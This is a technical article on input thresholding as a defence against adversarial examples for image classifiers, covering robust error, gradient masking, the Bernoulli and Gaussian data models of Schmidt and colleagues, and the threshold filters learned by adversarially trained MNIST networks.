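# Input thresholding and binarization as a defence against adversarial examples

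## Adversarial examples and what an input threshold does to them

Input thresholding, or binarization, is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. It replaces each input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, with one of two values, depending on whether the original exceeds a cut-off. The classifier receives only the two-valued result, so a change that leaves a pixel on the same side of the cut-off does not affect the classification.

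Handwriting recognition software commonly converts grey scans to black and white before reading them, for reasons unrelated to adversarial attacks. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) drew on this practice. It argued that digit classifiers train on nearly binary images, so grey values cause them to make errors, and that this alone might account for almost all the effectiveness of adversarial examples. This was partly right for handwritten digits, but on photographs thresholding gave little protection once attackers adapted to it.

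### Budgets and errors

An attacker with no limits could simply swap one picture for another, so a definition of adversarial examples has to bound the change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input x′ as a valid adversarial example for x if its distance from x is at most some small ε and the classifier gets it wrong. The number ε is the attacker's budget. The distance that matters most here is the sup-norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single input value:

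‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Under this limit, the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The assumption is that changes this small do not alter what the picture shows.

According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), early work adopted the sup-norm as a convention because digital devices round away small differences in brightness, and the paper calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by ε gives the same sup-norm as changing every pixel by ε, although a person would hardly notice the first change and might well notice the second. The sup-norm suits thresholding very well because both the limit and the defence work pixel by pixel.

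Let f be a classifier and (x, y) a randomly drawn input with its correct label. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, work with two error rates, which for the sup-norm are:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ]

Standard and robust accuracy are one minus standard and robust error, respectively. Robust error is never smaller than standard error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged, and it cannot decrease as ε grows.

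Nobody can try every allowed x′, and Carlini and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is usually intractable to compute. Researchers instead run an attack and report the share of inputs still classified correctly. That share is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on machine learning in voting, reports a network whose measured robustness was 0 at a budget of 64/255 and 0.453 at 255/255. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, since every change available under the smaller budget is also available under the larger one. The measured increase occurred because the attack worked badly at the larger budget.

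### Two datasets, and how to train against an attacker

Research on this subject often uses two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) report in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* that 81% of the pixels in the test images are exactly 0, the value for black. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) puts about 82% of MNIST pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread somewhat evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 3,072 values, three per pixel, and many of them are in the middle of the range.

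The standard way to make a network robust on either collection is adversarial training, that is, training on attacked versions of the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast it as a contest between two optimizations. With L for the loss (a number that is high when the network is wrong) and θ for the network's weights, the aim is

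minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the usual tool for it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a small step λ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

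xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + λ · sgn ∇L(xₖ) )

Here Π stands for the pulling back. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Schmidt and colleagues used 20 PGD steps on MNIST with λ = 2.5ε/20, which lets a pixel travel the full distance ε in eight steps. Adversarial training is many times slower than ordinary training because each of the 20 steps needs its own gradient computation for every training image before the network's weights change.

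Robust accuracy also seems to need more training data than standard accuracy. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, which can be either standard or robust. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted its training images fully, even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. The corresponding MNIST network kept around 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and concluded that accurate and robust models generally require more examples than merely accurate ones, and that the number of extra examples depends on the distribution of the data.

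### The threshold rule

Thresholding maps a pixel with value v to T(v), which is 1 if v ≥ t and 0 otherwise, where t is the cut-off. An attacker with budget ε can change the pixel to any value between v − ε and v + ε. If |v − t| > ε, all of these values are on the same side of t as v, so the attacker cannot change the thresholded value.

If |v − t| < ε, the attacker can move the pixel to either side of the cut-off and so choose its output. The tie convention matters only when the distance is exactly ε. A pixel that far below the cut-off can reach it and flip to 1, but a pixel that far above cannot get below it to flip to 0.

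Suppose the threshold is t = 0.5 and the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The attacker can raise a near-black pixel of 0.02 only to 0.32, so its output remains 0. A near-white pixel of 0.98 can fall only to 0.68, so its output remains 1. But a grey pixel of 0.45 is only 0.05 from the threshold, and the attacker needs just a sixth of the budget to change its output from 0 to 1. Thresholding amplifies the perturbation of that pixel, turning a change of 0.05 in the image into a change of 1 in the classifier's input.

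Coutinho and colleagues extend the rule to whole images. With one cut-off per pixel, they count the pixels for which |v − t| ≤ ε. The thresholded versions of x and x′ can differ in at most that many pixels. If the count is zero, the classifier receives the same input whatever the attacker does, so its answer cannot change. If the count is above zero, some pixels can flip, which may or may not change the answer. Coutinho and colleagues also warn that safety around one image does not guarantee safety for images in general.

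On MNIST, with a single cut-off at 0.5 and ε = 0.15, only 2.9% of pixels can flip, or about 23 of the 784 in an average image. For ε = 0.3, a rough estimate can be made from the proportions in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*. If a tenth of the pixels are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, three quarters of those can flip, which is 7.5% of all pixels, or 59 per image. The same method gives 3.75% at ε = 0.15, compared with the measured 2.9%, so the estimate is probably somewhat high. A threshold protects background pixels best. The paper also reports that attacks often altered these pixels, and that the classifier recovered the correct label once the alterations were removed.

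The position of the cut-off matters as much as the budget. With a cut-off of 0.14 instead of 0.5, a budget of 0.15 can flip every pure black pixel, and these make up 81% of the pixels in the test set.

### The grey image and the choice of scale

No defence works at every budget. On the 0-to-1 scale, each pixel lies within 0.5 of the middle value, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. The classifier has to give all these identical rectangles the same label, so it can be robustly right about at most one class. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this as a sanity check, since any claim to beat random guessing at a sup-norm budget of 0.5 must be mistaken.

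Thresholding at 0.5 reaches this limit for exactly binary images. Every pixel is 0 or 1, exactly 0.5 from the cut-off, so any budget below 0.5 leaves the thresholded image unchanged, and no other defence could tolerate a larger budget. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy thresholded MNIST model as robust to changes of up to about 0.5. This can hold only approximately, because real digits contain some grey pixels, which flip under much smaller changes.

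Some papers put black at −1 and white at +1 instead of at 0 and 1. The conversion is z = 2x − 1, which moves the middle cut-off from 0.5 to 0 and doubles all differences, including budgets. The limit of 0.5 becomes 1, and Schmidt and colleagues accordingly state that thresholding at 0 undoes every sup-norm attack on ±1 data as long as ε < 1. Budgets for photographs are often given on the 0-to-255 scale of the original image files. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives its training budgets as 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 figure is on the 0-to-255 scale and is roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget when both are put on the same scale.

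| | 0-to-1 scale | ±1 scale | 0-to-255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | 0 and 255 |
| Middle cut-off | 0.5 | 0 | 127.5 |
| Usual MNIST budget | 0.3 | 0.6 | 76.5 |
| Usual CIFAR-10 budget | 0.031 | 0.063 | 8 |
| Grey-image limit | 0.5 | 1 | 127.5 |

The MNIST budget is larger partly because people can still read the digits. Carlini and colleagues observe that humans can often identify an MNIST digit under noise of size 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable.

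### Flat steps and masked gradients

A threshold can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, through gradient masking. In gradient masking, a model seems to resist attack because its gradients are useless to the attacker, although adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues stress that such a defence can stop gradient-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

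Thresholding causes this more or less by construction. The function T is a step, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel is the gradient with respect to the thresholded pixel multiplied by the slope of T, so it is zero too. PGD then has no direction to move in and returns the image it started from. If PGD starts from a random point, as it often does, it only adds random noise to the image. The grey pixel of 0.45 from the earlier example has a gradient of zero, even though a change of 0.05 flips it.

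A zero gradient can therefore reflect real protection, if the pixel is far from the cut-off, or hide a weakness, if the pixel is near it. A plain PGD attack gets a zero gradient in both cases, so a high score against it is almost no evidence that a thresholded model is robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the effect of such steps "shattered gradients". Their BPDA attack gets round it by replacing the step with a smooth function when computing gradients. Attacks that use no gradients are another check. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, partly because one of them needs no gradients, which makes gradient masking unlikely to inflate the result.

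### Three senses of "cheap"

Thresholding takes almost no computation, just one comparison per pixel. But a defence can be undemanding in several other ways, and it may well have one of these advantages without the others.

Thresholding inputs might reduce the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy. If robust accuracy normally requires more data than standard accuracy, a defence that removed the difference would be valuable where data are scarce. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a threshold removes this difference in a simple model whose inputs are noisy copies of a binary pattern.

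Thresholding can also save computation if it makes adversarial training unnecessary. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, consider MNIST peculiar because binarizing its images yields models about as robust as adversarial training does. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, criticized the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for doing "not much better than simple input binarization".

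Finally, a defence may make robustness easy to prove or rule out, whether or not it makes robustness likely. Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even a modestly sized network is often computationally intractable. A threshold helps by leaving a finite number of cases. If n pixels of an image lie within ε of the cut-off, the attacker can produce exactly 2ⁿ different thresholded images, and checking them all shows whether the network is robust on that image. With 23 such pixels, the MNIST average at ε = 0.15, there are about 8.4 million cases, which a computer can check. With 59, the rough estimate for ε = 0.3, there are more than 10¹⁷, which is too many to check by brute force.

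A simple classifier behind the threshold can make the enumeration unnecessary. Coutinho and colleagues study one named WiSARD, which divides the binary image into groups of bits and gives each class a point for every group whose pattern occurred in that class during training. If the attacker can alter q of the groups, the leading class can lose at most q points and a rival can gain at most q. A lead of more than 2q points therefore proves that no attack within the budget changes the answer, and checking for such a lead only requires counting points.

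## A data model in which one threshold removes the extra need for examples

To find out how many training examples robustness requires, Schmidt and colleagues defined two artificial data models simple enough to analyse with probability theory. In their Bernoulli model, every input is a noisy copy of one hidden binary pattern. A single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for such data, but a linear classifier needs many more to withstand a sup-norm attack. Thresholding the input first reduces the number to one again. In their Gaussian model, the noise is continuous, and every learning algorithm needs the extra examples.

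### A hidden pattern and its noisy copies

The hidden pattern θ* is a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. Geometrically, it is one corner of a d-dimensional cube, whose corners form the set {±1}^d. There are two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Inputs of class +1 resemble θ*, and inputs of class −1 resemble the opposite corner, −θ*. Given the label, each coordinate of the input x is random and independent of the others:

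xᵢ = yθ*ᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ

xᵢ = −yθ*ᵢ with probability 1/2 − τ

The parameter τ controls how difficult classification is. At τ = 0 the input contains no information about the label, and at τ = 1/2 it contains no noise. The interesting cases have small τ. With τ = 0.08, for example, each coordinate agrees with the pattern of its class only 58% of the time, but 10,000 coordinates together nearly always identify the class.

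Schmidt and colleagues based the model on the nearly binary images of MNIST, and this near-binary quality is the only feature of digits it keeps. Its pixels are independent and each class has one template, whereas neighbouring pixels in real digits tend to match and people write the same numeral in several shapes. The model's inputs use the ±1 scale, so a budget of 0.6 in the model corresponds to the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

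### One example is enough when nobody attacks

Suppose a linear classifier learns from one labelled example (x, y) by setting its weights to w = yx. Multiplying by the label makes w a noisy copy of θ*, whichever class the example comes from. The classifier labels a new input x′ with the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x′⟩ = Σᵢ wᵢx′ᵢ. If y′ is the correct label of x′, the classifier is right whenever the score y′⟨w, x′⟩ is positive.

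Each coordinate adds either +1 or −1 to the score. It adds +1 if the old and the new example both agree with the pattern at that coordinate, or if both disagree with it. The probability of this is

(1/2 + τ)² + (1/2 − τ)² = 1/2 + 2τ²

so a coordinate contributes 4τ² on average. Over d coordinates the mean score is 4τ²d, while its standard deviation is about √d. The mean is therefore 4τ²√d standard deviations above zero. This ratio stays constant as d grows if τ shrinks like d^(−1/4), and the fourth root in the theorem comes from here. Theorem 8 in the paper states that if τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4), for some universal constant c, then with high probability over the training example the classifier has a standard error of at most 1%.

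With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, the mean score is 4 × 0.0064 × 10,000 = 256, and the standard deviation is about 100. Treating the score as normally distributed gives an error of about 0.5%. The exact error depends on the training example, but about 95% of possible training examples give a classifier with an error below 1%.

The formal proof gives a weaker result than this calculation. It bounds the error by exp(−2τ⁴d), which is 44% in the example, and guarantees an error of at most 1% at this d only if τ is at least 0.123. The bound is loose because Schmidt and colleagues chose the inequalities in the proof for simplicity rather than for good constants.

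### How an attacker defeats the linear classifier

An attacker who knows w can shift every coordinate of x′ by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Coordinate i then costs the classifier ε|wᵢ|, and all of them together cost ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No allowed change can do more damage. A linear classifier is thus robustly right on x′ exactly when

y′⟨w, x′⟩ > ε‖w‖₁

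In the example, all 10,000 weights are +1 or −1, so the attack lowers the score by 10,000ε. An ε of 0.0256 cancels the mean score of 256 and raises the error to about one half. In an ordinary greyscale image, this is a change of about three brightness levels out of 255.

An attack does damage because its changes are coordinated, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each coordinate receives random noise between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation of the score rises only from 100 to about 104, and the error stays below 1%. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 could subtract 5,000 from the score. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that, in a nearly identical model, a linear classifier withstands random noise of a given size but not an attack of that size.

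A linear learner becomes more robust with more examples, because its weights then follow the pattern more closely. With a budget of ε = 0.08, the one-example classifier's score drops by 800 from a mean of 256, so it is almost always wrong. If the learner has 33 examples and sets each weight to the sign that most of them indicate, about 82% of its weights are correct and its robust error falls to just under 1%.

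Theorem 9 says how this requirement grows with d. It takes τ = c₁·d^(−1/4), a budget ε below 3τ and any γ between 0 and 1/2. If a learner has to output a linear classifier and knows nothing about θ* in advance, its expected robust error is at least 1/2 − γ whenever the number of examples n satisfies

n ≤ c₂ · ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

When ε is of the same order as τ, the right-hand side is of order √d / log d. One example was enough for standard accuracy in any dimension.

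The proof rests on the learner's uncertainty about each single coordinate of θ*. Before any data arrive, θ*ᵢ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One example at τ = 0.08 shifts the odds to 58 against 42, so the expected value of θ*ᵢ becomes 0.16 or −0.16. Schmidt and colleagues show that after n examples, with probability at least 1 − γ/2, the expected value of every coordinate still lies within

±15τ·√(2n log(4d/γ))

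The average score on a new input is 2τ⟨w, θ*⟩. Whatever weights the learner picks, its expected size is therefore at most

30τ²·√(2n log(4d/γ)) · ‖w‖₁

The attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₁ appears in both expressions, rescaling the weights does not change which is larger, and only a larger n can raise the first above the second. Solving for n gives a requirement of order ε²/(τ⁴ log d), which is of order ε²d/log d when τ is of order d^(−1/4). The factor γ² enters when the proof turns this statement about an average into one about the error rate.

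This is a result about very large d, and it gives no information at d = 10,000. With the constants that Schmidt and colleagues actually prove, the condition on n reads

n ≤ ε²γ² / (5000·τ⁴·log(4d/γ))

For τ = 0.08, γ = 1/4 and ε just under its limit of 0.24, the right-hand side is about 0.0015, so the theorem does not rule out success with a single example. If τ keeps shrinking as 0.8·d^(−1/4), the theorem rules this out only when the input has more than 20 billion coordinates. The one-example classifier still fails at ε = 0.0256, but the evidence for this is the direct calculation rather than the theorem.

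### A limit that more examples cannot move

For larger budgets, a linear classifier fails even if it is built from the true pattern θ*. Its average score is 2τ⟨w, θ*⟩, which is at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the attacker subtracts ε‖w‖₁. Once ε is above 2τ, the average score under attack is negative for every choice of weights. Schmidt and colleagues prove that beyond 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples it is trained on. At 3τ, the classifier with weights θ* has a robust error close to 100%, although its standard error in this regime is almost zero. In the example, 2τ is 0.16 and 3τ is 0.24.

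The general bound is only 1/6 because some linear classifiers are inaccurate but robust. A classifier that uses a single coordinate has a score of +1 or −1, and a perturbation with a budget below 1 cannot change the score's sign. Its robust error at any such budget therefore equals its standard error, 42%. Using more coordinates makes the classifier more accurate on clean inputs but gives the attacker more coordinates to perturb. Nakkiran proves a quantitative version of this trade-off for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1.

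In Nakkiran's model, every coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51, and the attacker's budget is 1/2. The n coordinates then sum to about 0.02n in favour of the right answer, but the attacker can subtract n/2. The learner already knows the pattern, so a shortage of data cannot explain this failure, and Nakkiran concludes that robustness may require a more complex type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues emphasize the number of examples instead. Both explanations apply to the Bernoulli model, where a linear learner lacks data if the budget is well below 2τ and no linear rule is good enough if it is well above 2τ.

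### Thresholding first

The remedy is the threshold T, a nonlinear step that here has its cut-off at 0 and outputs +1 or −1. By Theorem 10, if τ ≥ c·d^(−1/4), the learner that stores w = yx from one example and applies T to every new input has, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1% for any ε < 1.

Every coordinate of an unattacked input x is exactly 1 away from the cut-off, so an attack with a budget below 1 cannot move any coordinate across it. Any attacked version x′ therefore satisfies T(x′) = x, and the classifier gives the same answer as it would without an attack. This makes its robust error equal to its standard error, which Theorem 8 bounds by 1%.

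This argument covers every x′ within the budget, including those that no known attack would find, so gradient masking cannot explain the result. It also doesn't require the hidden pattern or a linear classifier. For any exactly binary data and any classifier f, thresholding first gives a robust error equal to the standard error of f, as long as ε < 1. The coordinates may depend on one another in any way. If a task with binary inputs takes 5,000 examples to learn to a given standard accuracy, thresholding gives the same robust accuracy with those 5,000. The Bernoulli model is needed only to reduce the number of examples to one and to show how much worse a linear classifier does without the threshold.

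The table gives robust errors for d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, again treating the scores as normally distributed.

| Budget ε (±1 scale) | Linear, one example | Linear, pattern known | Threshold first, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | near 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 6% | near 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.026 | about 50% | near 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.08 | near 100% | near 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.16 | near 100% | about 50% | 0.5% |
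| 0.24 | near 100% | near 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | near 100% | near 100% | 0.5% |

At a budget of 0.08, a linear classifier given the pattern does better than the thresholded one because it has more information. At budgets of 0.16 and above, the thresholded classifier needs only a single training example to do better.

### Linear learners as the data grow

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a Bernoulli model, a linear learner that trains against the attack may not get steadily closer to an ordinary one as examples accumulate. The paper compares two linear learners with a cap on the size of each weight. One maximizes the average score on the training examples, and the other maximizes the average score under attack. The comparison measures how much worse the second learner scores than the first on new, unattacked inputs.

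The robust learner never outperforms the other in this comparison. In the notation of Schmidt and colleagues, how the gap between them changes with more data depends on whether ε is below 2τ, the same budget at which the pattern itself stops working as a set of weights. If ε is below 2τ, the gap tends to widen at first and later shrinks to zero. If ε is above 2τ, the gap tends to keep widening towards a positive limit. The theorem describes this trend, and the actual curve fluctuates around it. For τ = 0.08, the trend is upward until at least 57 examples when ε = 0.08 and until at least 211 when ε = 0.15.

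This happens because, in the robust learner's objective, a weight of size |wᵢ| adds |wᵢ| times the average agreement seen in training, and the attack subtracts ε|wᵢ|. The learner therefore keeps coordinate i only if the average of yxᵢ over its examples is larger than ε in absolute value. Many averages exceed ε by chance when there are few examples, but they get close to 2τ as the number of examples grows. If ε is larger than 2τ, the learner then discards nearly all the coordinates, including information that would have helped on clean inputs.

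These results concern the score on clean inputs, so they do not show that robust accuracy gets worse with more data. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) tracks the robust model's own test loss as the training set grows. More data always helps against a weak attacker but hurts against a strong one, except perhaps when the training set is still very small. With an attacker of intermediate strength, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again.

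If the coordinates are exactly ±1 and ε is below 1, the threshold T removes all of these effects. It turns every attacked training example back into the original, so adversarial training becomes the same as ordinary training. The gap that Chen and colleagues study is therefore zero at every sample size.

### Gaussian noise, where the threshold does not help

The Gaussian model also has a hidden pattern θ* and two equally common classes, but its inputs are continuous. The pattern is a real vector with Euclidean length about √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. An input of class y is yθ* plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. As in the Bernoulli model, one example is enough for a standard classification error of 1%, if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

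Robustness is much more expensive here. Theorem 6 takes σ = c₁·d^(1/4) and draws the pattern at random from a normal distribution. Any learner whatsoever then has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2 if

n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d / log d

A lower bound of this kind can't show an error above one half, since a classifier that always gives the same answer is robustly right on one of the two classes. The theorem doesn't limit the learner's computing power or restrict it to linear classifiers, so it also applies to a threshold or a deep network with a threshold in front. The bound is nearly tight. For budgets up to 1/4 and a somewhat smaller σ, averaging the labelled examples gives a robust linear classifier once n reaches a constant times ε²√d.

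The proof uses an attack that needs no knowledge of the classifier. Given n examples, θ* has a normal posterior distribution whose mean, μ, is the average of the examples shrunk towards zero. Given these examples, new inputs of class +1 are centred on μ and those of class −1 on −μ. If every coordinate of μ is within ±ε, the attacker can subtract μ from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier trained on those examples can do better than guessing. When there are few examples, the shrinkage is strong enough to keep μ within this limit.

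As with the linear bound in the Bernoulli model, the proved constants make this result informative only for very large d. For d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, the condition is n ≤ 0.02, which excludes even one example. If σ grows as half of d^(1/4), d must be nearly 90 million before the result shows that one example is too few. The effect of a threshold at d = 10,000 therefore has to be calculated directly.

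Suppose every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, with σ = 5. Thresholding a clean input at zero gives signs that each match the class pattern with probability 57.9%. The thresholded data therefore follow a Bernoulli model with τ = 0.079, almost the same as in the earlier example. A learner that thresholds its one training example and stores the signs has a mean score of about 250 with a standard deviation of 100, so it misclassifies about 0.6% of clean inputs. Without an attacker, a classifier behind the threshold would receive nearly the same data from either model.

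But the attacker changes the input before thresholding, when the two models are very different. Every coordinate in the Bernoulli model is 1 away from the threshold, while values in the Gaussian model are spread widely around it. About 391 of the 10,000 coordinates in a new Gaussian input are within ε = 0.25 of zero, so the attacker can flip their signs. Roughly half of these, about 195, count towards the right answer. Flipping one changes its contribution from +1 to −1, so flipping them all lowers the mean score by about 390, from 250 to about −140. The robust error is then about 92%.

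The classifier would have done better without the threshold. The plain linear classifier w = yx has a mean score of 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The same attack lowers the score by about 10,170, which gives a robust error of about 53%, no better than guessing. Thresholding makes the error worse because it discards the size of each coordinate, and in Gaussian data a large value is stronger evidence about the class than a small one.

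Later work has found the same gap in other settings. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies models that learn a new task from labelled examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. For Gaussian data and an attack limited in Euclidean length, one example in the prompt is enough to come within a fixed distance of the best possible standard error, but coming equally close to the best possible robust error takes on the order of √d examples. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that about √d additional unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model, which helps where images are plentiful and labelling them is expensive.

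Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons their Gaussian bound might not apply to real images. The noise may be smaller than the theorem assumes, or the learning algorithm may use prior information about the pattern. The bound averages over all possible patterns, so an algorithm suited to the patterns found in real images could do better on those while failing on most others.

### How much of the model has to be true

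Theorem 10 assumes exactly binary inputs, a threshold midway between the two values, and a perturbation budget below 1. Small departures from these assumptions do little harm.

Suppose each clean coordinate is +1 or −1 plus noise of size at most ρ. After the attack, a coordinate near +1 is at least 1 − ρ − ε, which is positive if ρ + ε < 1. The same holds with the signs reversed for a coordinate near −1. Thresholding therefore recovers the original binary pattern exactly, and the theorem still holds. For example, if the noise is at most 0.3, the theorem holds for any ε below 0.7.

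Moving the cut-off from 0 to some other value t has a similar effect. The cut-off is then closer to one of the two values, and the condition becomes ρ + ε + |t| < 1. With a cut-off of 0.2 and the same noise, the condition holds for ε below 0.5. If the data are exactly binary, the right cut-off is easy to find, because one example almost certainly contains both values and the learner can take their midpoint. It is harder if the coordinates have different scales. In the model of Chen and colleagues, coordinate j takes the values θ(j) and −θ(j), and a threshold at zero protects it only while ε is below θ(j). A coordinate with a small θ(j) can therefore be changed by a small attack, even though it can be just as informative as one with a large θ(j).

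Unbounded noise rules out an exact guarantee, but performance may decline only gradually. If we add normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the example with d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, and set ε = 0.5, an attacker can push about 62 coordinates of a new input across the cut-off. Flipping those that count towards the right answer lowers the mean score of 256 by about 64 and raises the robust error from 0.5% to just under 3%.

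In general, the result depends on the share of coordinates within ε of the cut-off. In the same case, the one-example classifier keeps a positive mean score only while this share is below about 2.5%. For a classifier that knows the whole pattern, the limit is nearly 14%, so extra training data can make up for some grey coordinates. The Gaussian example had 3.9% of its coordinates in this range, too many for one training example.

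The budget limit itself is firm, as at ε = 1 the attacker can turn every input into the same uniform grey.

The theorem also assumes that a simple classifier is enough once the original bits are restored. Nakkiran calls rounding "specific to the binary setting" and gives a second construction in which preprocessing is not enough. Most of the input consists of random bits, and the label is a function of them that is extremely hard to compute. One extra coordinate also indicates the label, as it is 0 for one class and ε for the other. An ordinary classifier can use this coordinate to label every input correctly, but an attacker can erase the difference, and a threshold at 1/2 erases it too. Thresholding restores the other bits for small ε, but a classifier that relies on them has to compute the hard function. This kind of preprocessing can therefore protect a signal only if it is large compared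 with the attacker's budget.

Real data may not resemble either model. Xiong and colleagues list the difference between Gaussian and Bernoulli data among the main findings of their survey, but they also warn that most theoretical work in this area relies on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that thresholding might seem specific to their model, so they also tried it on MNIST, where it reduced the number of examples a network needed.

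## The threshold filters that adversarially trained digit classifiers learn

Adversarial training can produce something close to a threshold without anyone building one in. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports in an appendix that, after training against a sup-norm attack, the first layer of its MNIST networks had turned into a few filters that remove dark pixels and let bright ones through. This suggests that thresholds are useful on real digits as well as in the Bernoulli model. However, the same appendix reports that similar changes made by hand gave no robustness.

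### Three filters out of 32

The networks are small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, then a layer of 1,024 units before the output. A filter in the first layer is a small grid of weights that slides over the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, then sums the products and a constant called a bias. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Filters in ordinary networks usually combine several neighbouring pixels, for example to respond to an edge.

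Mądry and colleagues compared one standard network with two that they had trained adversarially at ε = 0.3. The two robust networks differed only in their random starting weights. Both ended up using just 3 of their 32 first-layer filters, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter reads one pixel at a time and computes

ReLU(αx − β)

where x is the pixel's value, α is the weight and −β is the bias. The output is zero until x exceeds β/α, and from there it rises in a straight line with slope α. The first layer therefore makes three copies of the image, each with a different cut-off.

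Since only three of the 32 copies contain anything, less than a tenth of the weights in the second layer can matter. Many of these are also close to zero, and the rest cover a much wider range of values than in the standard network. The output layer's weights look roughly alike in all three networks, but the class biases differ. A class bias is a fixed amount that the network adds to one digit's score, whatever the image shows. These biases are very uneven in both robust networks and follow a similar pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack, so the network needs stronger evidence to predict them.

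### What one filter lets through

The appendix does not list the learned constants, so the following example uses α = 1 and β = 0.4, with a budget of 0.3. The last column shows what a hard threshold with the same cut-off would return.

| Clean pixel | Range under attack | Clean filter output | Filter output under attack | Hard threshold under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
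| 0.05 | 0 to 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.68 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.28 to 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker cannot raise a pixel of 0.1 or less above the cut-off, and nearly all of a digit's background is this dark. The filter does not protect bright pixels. If the attacker darkens a pixel of 0.98 by 0.3, the whole change reaches the next layer, whereas a hard threshold would remove it. Changes to grey pixels have less effect with the filter than with a hard threshold. Brightening a pixel of 0.2 can raise the filter's output only to 0.1, but it can flip a hard threshold's output from 0 to 1.

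After each convolutional layer, the network keeps only the largest output in every 2 by 2 block. To activate a dark block, an attacker therefore needs to raise only one of its four pixels above the threshold.

Mądry and colleagues describe the filters as immune to changes in any pixel below β − ε, which is exact only if α = 1. The filter outputs zero for an attacked pixel as long as α(x + ε) ≤ β, so it is immune for pixels up to β/α − ε. With α = 2, β = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.4 and the filter is immune for pixels up to 0.1, but the simpler formula gives a limit of 0.5.

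Two filters with different cut-offs can together protect bright pixels too. Consider the difference

ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)

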